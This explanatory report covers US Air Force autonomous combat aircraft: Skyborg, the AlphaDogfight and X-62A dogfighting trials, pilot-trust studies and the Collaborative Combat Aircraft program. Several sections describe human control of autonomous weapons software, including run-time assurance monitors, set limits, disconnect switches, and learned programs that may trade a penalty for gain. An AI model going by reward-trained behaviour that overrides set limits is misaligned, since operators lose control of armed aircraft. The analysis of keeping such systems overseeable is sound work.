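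An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and banked at 60 degrees has a turn radius of about 2.4 kilometres. If it is flying straight at a fence, it has to start turning at least that far away to avoid crossing it. At the same speed, an aircraft limited to 30 degrees of bank needs about 7.1 kilometres. Different aircraft therefore have to turn at different distances to follow the same rule, "stay inside the fence", and engineers have to give the software new figures each time they move it to another aircraft.

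AFRL has published little about how the core connected to each aircraft's flight controls. The core most likely sent instructions to the aircraft's existing flight computer, which moved the control surfaces and kept the aircraft stable. The same software release flew two drones with different engines and wings, which would have been very hard if the core had moved each surface itself. Have Raider II similarly had a gateway between the added processor and VISTA's flight control computer. The Air Force's 2019 request to industry also listed separate sensor payloads and flight computers as desirable, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Skyborg unmanned combat aircraft to push bounds of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

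Such a boundary matters for safety because engineers can test simple flight software thoroughly, but cannot easily predict everything that complex tactical software will do. Matt Duquette, an engineer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, described two remedies in the laboratory's announcement of the program. Engineers can prove during design that the software will always behave in certain ways, or check its behaviour while it runs. He thought the second, known as run-time assurance, was more practical.

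In a typical design for run-time assurance, the complex software generates a manoeuvre and a much simpler program predicts where it would lead. If the aircraft would cross a geofence or exceed its flight envelope, the simple program blocks the manoeuvre and flies a safe one, such as a level turn away. Engineers then have to prove only that the simple program works. This protects the aircraft from crashing, but the complex software can still send it along a safe route to the wrong target.

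AFRL (2021) also said that in combat the core would make decisions under rules of engagement "set by manned teammates" and within constraints that people had set during mission planning. AFRL said Skyborg would give pilots information for their own decisions too, but did not make clear when the software would act within the rules and when it would only advise.

### The flights of 2021

AFRL tested the core in a campaign called Autonomous Attritable Aircraft Experimentation. The first aircraft was the UTAP-22 Mako, a 19-foot jet that Kratos had developed from a target drone. The second was the MQ-20 Avenger, a much larger jet made by General Atomics.

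| Date | Aircraft and place | Duration | What the core did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2021 | Mako, from Tyndall Air Force Base, Florida | 2 hours 10 minutes | Basic flying, navigation commands, geo-fences, flight limits, coordinated manoeuvres |
| By 5 May 2021 | Mako, two more flights in the same series | Not reported | Flew in airspace shared with crewed fighters; an F-16 flew close beside it on 5 May |
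| 24 June 2021 | Avenger, Edwards Air Force Base, California | 2 hours 30 minutes | The same tasks as on 29 April |
| 26 October 2021 | Two Avengers, Edwards | "Multi-hour" | The two aircraft exchanged messages to coordinate their flying |

The Mako shared the airspace with up to four F-16s and F-15Es. Eglin said that Major Nathan McCaskey, the lead pilot for the tests, had flown a crewed fighter closer to an uncrewed aircraft under autonomous control than anyone before, but did not give the distance. VISTA had flown in formation with an F-16 in 2015, but it carried a safety pilot.

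In the June flight, an operator flew the Avenger to a steady altitude and then handed control to the core, according to AFRL's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event*. AFRL calls this operator a safety pilot, but the Avenger has no cockpit, so the person must have been on the ground. The flight took place less than two months after the Mako tests.

Skyborg's best evidence of portability came from moving the same software release to an aircraft from a different manufacturer, whereas Have Raider had kept its software on VISTA. However, both Skyborg aircraft performed only basic tasks, such as following a route inside a geofence, which is much the same for any jet. Attacking a defended target depends heavily on the aircraft's speed, sensors and weapons.

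The October flight added cooperation between drones. Edwards Air Force Base's *Skyborg Demonstrates Unmanned-Unmanned Autonomous Teaming at Orange Flag* says that the two Avengers communicated to coordinate their flight, followed navigation commands and stayed within their geofences. It does not say what formation they flew or whether they divided a task between them. Both Avenger tests took place during Orange Flag, a large test event, but neither account describes the drones carrying out a mission for the crewed aircraft there.

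The published accounts show that the core could fly these aircraft, but not how reliably. None reports the number of software faults, how closely the aircraft followed their routes, or how often an operator took back control.

### Who was giving the orders?

Eglin states that controllers on the ground commanded the core in the Mako flights, and it describes commands from an F-16 as a plan for the future. AFRL says that both airborne and ground stations monitored the first flight, so someone in the air may have been watching the drone.

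The Air Force had not yet carried out that plan by the end of October. After both Avenger tests, it said that later experiments would explore direct teaming between crewed aircraft and several drones controlled by the core. A ground station monitored each test.

General Atomics came closer in its own test on 25 August 2021. Someone aboard a King Air, a twin-propeller aeroplane standing in for a fighter, used a tablet to command a company-owned Avenger, according to GA-ASI (2021). The test showed that orders could come from another aircraft in flight, but a King Air's crew has more room and far less to do than a pilot alone in a fighter.

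No public evidence shows that a fighter pilot in the air ever commanded an aircraft flown by the Skyborg core. It may have happened, because the program made other flights whose details the Air Force did not announce, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Wildly Successful’ Skyborg Will Become Program of Record*. Brigadier General Dale White, who ran Skyborg's acquisition side, mentioned one such flight in June 2022 without saying what it tested.

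The clearest public case of fighter pilots controlling drones came after the program had closed. Hodges (2025), in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, describes a training event in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyries. Hodges calls this "a major leap", which suggests that fighter pilots had not been doing the same thing in 2021.

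The table compares the 2021 flights with the Air Force's plans for combat. The entries on breaking off are largely inferred.

| Decision | 2021 flights | Planned for combat |
|---|---|---|
| Where the drone flies | Ground controllers gave navigation commands; the core chose the path and throttle settings | Crewed lead assigns a task; the core works out the route |
| Where its sensors look | Not reported | The core searches an area and reports what it finds |
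| What counts as a target | No targets reported | The core detects possible threats and suggests options, under rules that people have set |
| Whether to fire | No weapons reported | Flight lead or mission commander consents |
| When to break off | Ground operators could presumably take back control; the core turned away from fences | Crewed lead recalls the drone, or the core evades a threat within its rules |

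The sensor entry is uncertain because the Mako may have carried a sensor. The War Zone reported that the aircraft that flew on 5 May had a new fairing above the air intake that looked like the housing of an infrared sensor for tracking aircraft. The Air Force did not say what the fairing was or who was using it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine expected people to be "on the loop" for uncrewed teammates in general but to verify and consent to any use of weapons, which would put them in the loop for firing. Skyborg's published tests covered only flying.

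### Doubts about cost and usefulness

The price target was hard to test because the lowest figure depended on an order of 100 or more, and the Air Force bought only a few Valkyries for experiments. AFRL's partnership with Kratos produced a flying jet in under three years, which is good evidence of quick development but does not show that a factory could build a combat-ready version for $2 million. The Avenger flights did not test the target either, because that aircraft was not designed to be cheap enough to lose.

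The Valkyrie's 500-pound payload, about the weight of two small guided bombs, also raised doubts about its usefulness. The Air Force answered that several drones together could carry more weapons and sensors and would give an enemy more aircraft to shoot at. This seems reasonable, but only if one pilot can direct several drones, which the 2021 flights did not test.

Others wondered whether the Air Force would ever use what it had developed. The War Zone pointed out that the Mako had flown with a Marine Corps attack jet in 2015 and asked why such capabilities still seemed confined to tests. *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the suspicion reasonable, since the Air Force's pilot-centred leadership had been slow to adopt remotely piloted drones and its budgets for autonomy had stayed modest for a decade. CSIS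 thinks a large increase in CCA funding in 2024 settled the doubt.

White had cited money as a more immediate reason for delay. He would not commit to a date for turning Skyborg into a formal procurement program, saying the Air Force had to balance it against everything else in his portfolio, according to AIAA's *USAF Backing Off 2023 Goal of Transitioning Skyborg Experiments*.

Caitlin Lee of the Mitchell Institute praised Skyborg's rapid testing but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force could not develop AI in isolation and had to keep integrating and optimizing it for a particular aircraft. White told reporters at the time that the most important thing was that the core worked on two completely different aircraft. Both may be right, because software for basic flying can move between aircraft fairly easily, while tactics probably need much more adjustment. Kearns had said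 something similar about moving software from an F-16 to a Reaper.

### What passed to CCA

Skyborg ended without meeting its original goal of putting an aircraft into operational use by 2023. White preferred to call this a "graduation", and said in August 2022 that CCA would not be "starting from zero". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Baldwin, an Air Force science official, later told a Defense News event that Skyborg would be "closing down" and moving into the CCA program in 2023, after one more demonstration of portable software. AFRL's *Skyborg* now lists the program as successfully concluded.

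Some of the work continued under a new budget heading, "autonomous collaborative platforms". The Air Force planned to use the funding to turn mature drones such as the Valkyrie into prototypes, according to Defense Daily.

White, whose office oversaw CCA, had also led Skyborg jointly with AFRL's commander, Major General Heather Pringle. He thought the joint leadership worked well because he could tell the laboratory what he needed and then use its results to plan a purchase. AFRL's *Autonomous Attritable Aircraft Experiment (AAAx)* (2022) says that the flight campaign shaped investment decisions for CCA's autonomy.

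The software itself is harder to trace. The government owned Skyborg's core, but in CCA, companies compete to supply the mission autonomy and the government controls the interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). A-GRA separates mission software from the aircraft's safety-critical flight software so that engineers can change one without changing the other, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*.

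Open Arsenal does not mention Skyborg, so it is an inference that A-GRA descended directly from the core. Both follow the same principle, but the Air Force no longer relies on a single core to apply it. A company can replace the software that plans the mission while the aircraft's maker remains responsible for keeping the aircraft in the air.

AFRL also kept flying the Valkyrie. It reported that a three-hour flight on 25 July 2023 used software trained by machine learning and built on the Skyborg partnership (AFRL, 2023).

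## Air combat flown by learned software, 2020–2026

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* traces some of the software behind the Valkyrie's 2023 flight to algorithms that first flew on VISTA, the modified F-16 from Have Raider. The Air Force renamed VISTA the X-62A in June 2021. The aircraft also flew for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began in 2019. ACE used dogfights, fights between aircraft within sight of each other, to test whether a pilot could leave the flying to software and manage the wider battle.

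### Written rules and learned skill

Have Raider's software probably planned its attacks using rules that people had written, and programmers can write a dogfighting program the same way. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes one that picks from a short list of responses. For example, if an opponent closes in from behind, the program slows sharply so that the opponent flies past.

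People can read such rules and predict what the program will do, but the program has trouble when a situation fits none of them. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, made the comparison with driving, where rules work well for cruise control but not for getting through New York traffic (Prince, in *The AI Test Force*).

In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a score, and the program learns by trial and error how to raise it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how Lockheed Martin trained a program with this method to fly a simulated F-16. The program received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, and it set the throttle and control surfaces 50 times per simulated second. A fight could last 300 seconds, which required 15,000 such choices.

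The program's way of turning a situation into control movements is called its policy. Training looks for the policy that gives the highest expected total, over a whole fight, of

r + αH

where r is the reward at each step, H measures how varied the program's choices are, and α sets how much variety counts. The second term rewards the program for trying different things, so that it doesn't settle on the first tactic that works.

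The contest's score was hard to learn from, because a program that began by moving the controls at random would hardly ever do any damage. A fighter did damage only when its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and within one degree of its nose. At 3,000 feet, one degree covers about 52 feet, little more than the length of an F-16. The damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, where d is the distance in feet, so it fell from 1 at the shortest range to 0 at the longest.

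Lockheed's engineers therefore added partial credit, with advice from fighter pilots. The program gained points for pointing towards its opponent or closing in from behind, and lost points for letting the opponent do the same. The engineers trained three policies. Two of them earned nothing extra for being behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. A fourth network chose ten times a second which of the three should fly.

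The program first trained against easy opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the engineers added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the program, and matched it most often with the ones that still beat it. One training run included tens of thousands of fights, and each of the three flying policies took up to a month to reach its best performance. If every fight ran to full length, 10,000 fights would contain 150 million control choices.

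The finished program was hard to predict. Identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics chips. Over thousands of steps, those differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places, but the program had no written rules they could have read to find the problem.

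*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by the Air Force colonel who directed operational testing of the F-35, describes a trade-off between rule-based and learned software. Rule-based programs are predictable but produce nothing new, while programs that learn everything from practice may find new tactics but can explain very little. Javorsek favoured combining them, with written rules governing learned skills.

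### AlphaDogfight, 2020

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether software could learn to dogfight before risking an aircraft on it in the ACE program. Eight teams took part, including a university institute and Lockheed Martin. In November 2019 and January 2020, their programs fought opponents that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had built. The finals, which the laboratory broadcast online from 18 to 20 August 2020, pitted the teams against each other and then the winner against a pilot.

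Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed in the last round by 16 kills to 4. Its program then won all five simulated duels against "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course who flew with a virtual reality headset. It won mostly with accurate head-on gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. Banger lasted longer only in the final duel, when he manoeuvred hard to prolong it.

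The program received its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. A real fighter has to estimate these from noisy sensors that can lose the target, and DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this "perfect state information" was unrealistic. The laboratory designed Banger's display to give him similar information, but he had to read it while flying, whereas the program could use every figure at once.

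Heron's result came from only five duels against one pilot, but it was not luck, since Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's runner-up also beat a weapons course graduate 5–0. Both results show that learned software can out-aim a very good pilot in a simulation that gives it complete information. The software also had fewer constraints than a pilot in the air because, according to The Washington Times (2024), it had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

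### The X-62A fights a real F-16

DARPA had planned to fly the software on small drones next but went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Between 1 and 16 December 2022, learned software piloted the aircraft on 12 test flights, by Edwards Air Force Base's count. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory each supplied a program. The opponents and weapons were simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator results.

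DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Valpiani called these flights the first in which machine learning controlled a fighter's flight path. The Air Force had previously kept such software away from flight controls because it was risky and no independent system could overrule it. The X-62A had such a system, and a safety pilot could disconnect the software at any time, as in Have Raider.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their closing speed rather than the speed of either jet.

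Hefron said the outcome of the dogfights was classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The public evidence from the flights is therefore about safety, and the safety record was good. The pilots aboard never had to take control from the software, either in the dogfights or in the flights leading up to them.

The sample was small, however, at 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 by the Air Force's count. If the software had a 13% chance of forcing a takeover on each flight, 21 flights without one would still happen about one time in 20. That calculation also assumes the software did not change, but the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the testing.

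Javorsek had raised this problem a year earlier. Developers of self-driving cars had thousands of vehicles and counted the miles between human interventions, while the Air Force had one or two test aircraft and very few flight hours. He proposed counting flight hours per intervention and turning whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft to collect enough hours.

### Two ways to make software obey a limit

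In the early ACE simulations, the software did not learn to avoid overloading the airframe. Hefron said the team added rules before the live flights on how "not to break the airplane."

Engineers can build a limit such as a minimum altitude into the score used to train a program. The 2020 contest set its floor at 1,000 feet, but Lockheed's program lost points for flying low above that height. The penalty rose from almost nothing at 1,400 feet to nearly its maximum at 1,200, which taught the program to leave a margin. The engineers also penalized low flying when they trained the network that switched between policies, because a sequence of switches could take the aircraft too low even though each policy avoided the ground when used alone. But a program trained this way may still accept a penalty for a large enough gain, or incur it by mistake in a situation it never practised.

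The alternative is run-time assurance, which keeps the limit in a separate program. AFRL's engineers favoured it for Skyborg. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested safety rules on the X-62A in a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS, which aimed to stop an autonomous aircraft from violating operating limits set by its users (Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

The second method is much more useful for a crewed lead aircraft. Its pilot can't retrain a neural network before a mission, but could set a minimum altitude or a boundary that the software can't cross.

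### The newest flights

The 2026 X-62A flights also replaced the perfect information that the software had in 2020 with data from a real sensor. In HAVE HEAT, another April project, the aircraft carried an infrared pod that tracked a live T-38 jet and passed the data to a learned program, which flew the intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights and contrasts them with earlier tests that used simulated target data.

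An infrared sensor measures the direction of a heat source well but its distance less directly, which made this problem harder than AlphaDogfight's. The maneuvering was less demanding than in a dogfight because the aim was to reach a good position behind or beside the target. Lockheed does not say how many intercepts the software attempted or whether the T-38 tried to escape.

An earlier student project, Have Remy, trained software to dodge missiles. The students defined the scenario, and Lockheed's simulator ran billions of practice missions within hours. The students then tested the software in flight at more than 100 test points, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). They also tested a monitor that checked whether the software was behaving as it had in simulation. Such a monitor could alert a pilot to a difference, perhaps before the software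 does anything visibly wrong.

Project VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) puts similar software on ordinary F-16s. The Air Force has modified six at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a small step towards the larger test fleet Javorsek wanted. King (2026) reports in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* that the modified jets began flying in June 2026 and that learned software first controlled one in July.

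The added equipment operates the jet's flight controls and sensors without changes to its core software, and the pilot uses a switch to hand over or take back control (DARPA, 2026). On the July flight, the pilot handled the take-off and stood ready to take over (Stars and Stripes, 2026). According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, engineers used a simulator before the flights to check that the autonomy could not exceed its limits "regardless of the commands given to it".

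### Measuring whether pilots trust it

General Mark Kelly, who led the Air Force's fighter command until early 2024, warned that pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless they believed the aircraft were safe to fly with. But pilots can also trust software too much. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a briefing from the ACE contractor SoarTech, defines too much and too little trust by comparing the pilot's belief about the software's performance with its actual performance. Suppose a pilot would win 60% of a given kind of fight and the software would win 40%. A pilot who thinks the software would win 80% trusts it too much and will leave it in control when they should take over. If the software would actually win 80% and the pilot thinks it would win 40%, the pilot trusts it too little.

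ACE looked for signs a computer could read during a fight to gauge how much pilots trusted the software, because asking them afterwards is too late to help them. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots each fly in live dogfight scenarios, nine in all, running a wider mission while an autonomous program controlled their aircraft. The researchers recorded how often the pilots switched the program off, how often they looked back to check on it, and how hard they were working.

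These measures worked as signs of trust when the researchers compared them with the pilots' own ratings. The measures could not yet show whether the trust was deserved, because a pilot who seldom checks the software may have good reason to rely on it or may be too busy to look.

SoarTech tried to correct pilots' trust in the software by displaying three things in a virtual reality cockpit: the software's assessment of whether it was winning, its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a warning of upcoming hard manoeuvres. Pilots found the first useful, though some wanted it only when the software was losing. The chance of winning was difficult to calculate, and an unreliable figure would be little help. The manoeuvre warning was not fully working in time for the evaluation.

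The software also changed its assessment several times a second, so SoarTech had to slow the display to a speed that people could follow. This delay would make it harder for a pilot to supervise a dogfight closely, because a display slow enough to read is always somewhat out of date.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that guided pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres. With it, pilots did better at their other tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the software more. But the software's control of the aircraft was only simulated, so the result concerns how pilots divide their attention and can't show whether the extra trust was justified. In both live-flight studies, the pilots sat inside the aircraft and could feel each turn, whereas a pilot leading an uncrewed wingman would have to judge the software from a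 distance.

### What a lead can still decide in a close fight

Two aircraft 2,000 feet apart and closing head-on at a combined 1,200 miles per hour would meet in a little over a second. Software that adjusted the controls 50 times a second, as Lockheed's did in 2020, would make more than 50 adjustments before they met. A lead could not read and approve a proposed manoeuvre in that time, let alone compare it with another.

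Most control over where the aircraft flies therefore has to come before the fight. Engineers choose which outcomes training rewards, and users set the limits the software cannot cross. The lead decides whether to start the software and when to stop it. VENOM's switch gives the pilot this control, and the pilot is on the loop for every manoeuvre.

Stopping the software is harder without a pilot aboard. In the X-62A, a safety pilot can disconnect it and fly the aircraft away. If a flight lead stops the software in an uncrewed jet, another program has to take over, and turning for home in front of an enemy fighter may be the worst thing it could do. Developers have to design that escape beforehand. The lead also needs a working data link to send the order to stop.

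The dogfights provide much less evidence about how software would choose targets or decide when to fire. Testers chose the opponent, and in AlphaDogfight the software did not decide when to fire, because the simulation counted damage whenever the opponent was in front of the nose at the right distance. On a real aircraft, a human lead who wanted to approve each burst of gunfire would probably miss most of the chances to shoot, so a lead who wanted to keep that decision would have to make it before the aircraft closed in.

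### How often would a CCA need to dogfight?

An uncrewed wingman that carries extra missiles or sensors for a fighter would probably not often have to act before the lead pilot could respond. It does most of its work at long range, where the pilot has far more time to decide than at close range. Two aircraft 40 kilometres apart, closing at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, have about 75 seconds before they meet. A pilot could use some of that time to confirm a target or refuse a shot.

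DARPA seems to give priority to fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. Its follow-on program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use the VENOM jets to develop software for such fights, with CCA among the intended users. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said dogfighting was only "the problem to solve" so that the school could begin testing learned software in the air.

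Pope and colleagues argue for starting with dogfighting because pilots must master basic fighter manoeuvres before they move on to escort missions or attacks on air defences. That order is reasonable for training people, but it is less clearly necessary for software, which can hold formation or fly a search pattern without having learned to dogfight.

Evading missiles is the strongest reason to give a CCA this kind of skill. Even an aircraft that stays far from enemy fighters may come under fire, and it would have only seconds to react. If it had to wait for the lead's approval, or if jamming had cut the link, it would probably be lost. The lead therefore has good reason to authorize evasion before take-off, even while controlling more closely where the aircraft goes the rest of the time.

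## The Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, 2022–2026

In 2022 the CCA program had experience from Skyborg to build on but no aircraft of its own. By 2026 two companies were building CCAs, and Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wanted at least 500 in service by 2032. He said they would fly "many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

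### Why the Air Force wants them

The Air Force's case for the program starts with the size of China's air force. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in 2024 that the United States could "never afford" enough crewed combat aircraft to keep a numerical edge over China, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. An aircraft without a cockpit can be smaller and cheaper, so the same money buys more of them.

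The fighters it already has also run out of missiles quickly. An F-35A can carry four medium-range AIM-120 air-to-air missiles internally without compromising its stealth. Once it has fired them, it must return to a base that may be more than a thousand kilometres away. A CCA flying nearby could carry extra missiles for it.

Pilots are scarce and take years to train. A flight lead could send a CCA into range of enemy missiles while staying farther back. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* links the Air Force's April 2026 budget testimony to Pentagon concern about missile capacity, pilot shortages and losses in a long war. The first batch, known as Increment 1, is intended for air superiority. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists ground attack, jamming and reconnaissance as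 other possible missions for the program.

### What the money buys

The Air Force keeps the price of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) secret. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programs, said only that the service was meeting or beating its goal of one-third the cost of an F-35. Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026) puts a recent F-35A at about $82.5 million, which makes the target for a CCA about $27.5 million.

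At that price, the Air Force could buy either two F-35As or one F-35A with three CCAs. For the F-35A, the missile figures below include only missiles carried internally. Each CCA's load is an assumption.

| | Two F-35As | One F-35A and three CCAs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $165 million | $165 million |
| Pilots at risk | 2 | 1 |
| Aircraft an enemy has to deal with | 2 | 4 |
| Missiles, if each CCA carries one | 8 | 7 |
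| Missiles, if each CCA carries two | 8 | 10 |

The mixed group puts half as many pilots at risk and gives the enemy twice as many aircraft to counter, but it may add few or no missiles. The case for CCAs as missile carriers therefore depends heavily on a lower price or a bigger load. Price estimates have ranged from $5 million to $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. One F-35A would cost as much as 16 CCAs priced at $5 million each.

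The comparison leaves out development and operating costs. The Air Force asked for about $1.4 billion to develop CCAs in fiscal 2027 alone, which would add more than $9 million to the cost of each aircraft if it buys 150, or less than $3 million if it buys 500. Fuel, maintenance and software licences cost extra. But a CCA could probably spend much more of its life parked than a fighter does, because its software does not need regular practice flights.

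At $27.5 million, a CCA would also cost far more than the $2 million to $3 million that AFRL wanted to pay for a Valkyrie. If one sortie in twenty ended in a loss, CCAs would cost about $1.4 million a sortie in lost aircraft, compared with $4.1 million for F-35As. A commander could accept losing a CCA more easily than losing a fighter and its pilot, but would hardly treat CCAs as disposable.

### From 1,000 on paper to two prototypes

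In March 2023, Kendall told his planners to assume a fleet of 1,000 CCAs. The figure was based on two CCAs for each of 200 new fighters, now called the F-47, and two for each of 300 F-35s. Rosenberg reports in *Aiming high* that Kendall called the number "somewhat arbitrary" and said the right ratio would depend on what the technology could support. He also said that CCAs would not reduce the number of crewed fighters the Air Force planned to have.

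In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to develop the first aircraft. They beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which could still offer their own designs for production, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics win more USAF money to develop robot wingmen* (2024). The following year, General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, announced the names YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. "Y" marks a prototype, "F" a fighter and "Q" an uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force had never before called an uncrewed aircraft a fighter, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026).

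| | FQ-42A Vengeance | FQ-44A Fury |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | General Atomics | Anduril |
| First flight of the prototype | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Where it carries weapons | Internal bay | Under the wings |
| Mission software first paired with it | Collins Aerospace | Shield AI |
| First missile shot | November 2026 | July 2026 |

Both jets have a combat radius of about 700 nautical miles (1,300 kilometres), meaning they can fly that far, carry out a mission and return. General Atomics developed the Vengeance from its earlier XQ-67A drone. The Vengeance carries its missiles in an internal bay, which hides them from radar and reduces drag but limits their size. The Fury's external mounts are simpler and probably allow bulkier weapons, but they make the aircraft somewhat less stealthy. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026)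 suggests that planners could use one type as a missile carrier and the other as a stealthy sensor platform.

### The crash of April 2026

Having two types also meant that a fault in one did not stop the whole program. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, and the YFQ-42A was flying again by 21 May.

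An aircraft balances on its centre of gravity, and its control surfaces work like levers around that point. An autopilot with the wrong figure for the centre of gravity will move them too much or too little. This is especially dangerous just after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and has little height in which to recover. General Atomics' president told Aviation Week that the faulty autopilot was a new design for the CCA prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

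The fault was in the flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft in the air, not in the mission autonomy that companies were competing to supply. A safety pilot like the one aboard VISTA might have saved the aircraft, but would also have been at risk. Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported his policy of accepting risk in testing to avoid it in operations.

### Production contracts and the goal of 500

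On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril production contracts, four months ahead of schedule. It had invited all five original bidders to compete again. Helfrich said the crash played no part in the decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The contracts cover three batches, but he would not say how many aircraft each batch contained or how the Air Force would divide them between the companies.

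At that point the Air Force aimed to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September, Meink announced a goal of at least 500 by 2032, which requires much faster production. If the Air Force has 150 at the end of 2030, it will need 175 deliveries a year to reach 500 by the end of 2032.

The factories may be able to manage that. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anduril finished its first Ohio-built Fury on 27 July after 126 days of work, on a line designed to build up to 150 a year. General Atomics has brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help raise its output, according to *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (Trevithick, 2026).

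Funding looks like the tighter limit. The Air Force requested $996.5 million to start buying CCAs in fiscal 2027, which would buy about 36 aircraft at $27.5 million each if all of it went to airframes. Buying 175 a year at that price would cost about $4.8 billion, nearly five times as much. Meeting the goal would require much larger budgets from Congress, a much lower price, or both.

### Why the software comes separately

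The Air Force buys mission autonomy software under contracts separate from the aircraft's, an approach it calls "software sold separately". An airframe may serve for decades, but its tactics may need to change within weeks of encountering a new enemy radar. Separate contracts let the Air Force make each change without going back to the aircraft's maker.

All the software must comply with A-GRA, the government's common interface, so the Air Force can replace software that performs poorly and keep the jets. A company receives its full licence fee only if its software gives operators a useful combat capability, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

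The Air Force made two kinds of award for this work in June 2026. Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI all joined a six-year pool from which the Air Force can order licences. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money for the first six months of development. This is why Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, counted six winners, while Breaking Defense counted three.

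After those six months, the Air Force will keep one or two of the three for another six. It plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027, and the winner must have software good enough for initial operational use by then. Companies it does not choose stay in the pool as a reserve.

The choice will be a much harder test of software portability than Skyborg, which moved only basic flying and navigation between aircraft. Collins first worked with the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI with Anduril's, so if either wins, its software will have to perform combat tasks on an aircraft it was not first paired with.

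Anduril said it found basic problems in its first approach to autonomy and carried out "a complete rebuild". In November 2026, Shield AI's software flew several CCAs in formation for the first time and had them practise tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

### The experimental unit

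The Air Force assigned the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how to use the aircraft while they were still being developed. The unit began as a small detachment in 2023 and became the equivalent of a squadron in June 2025, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026). Its members come from the part of the Air Force that will use the aircraft in combat.

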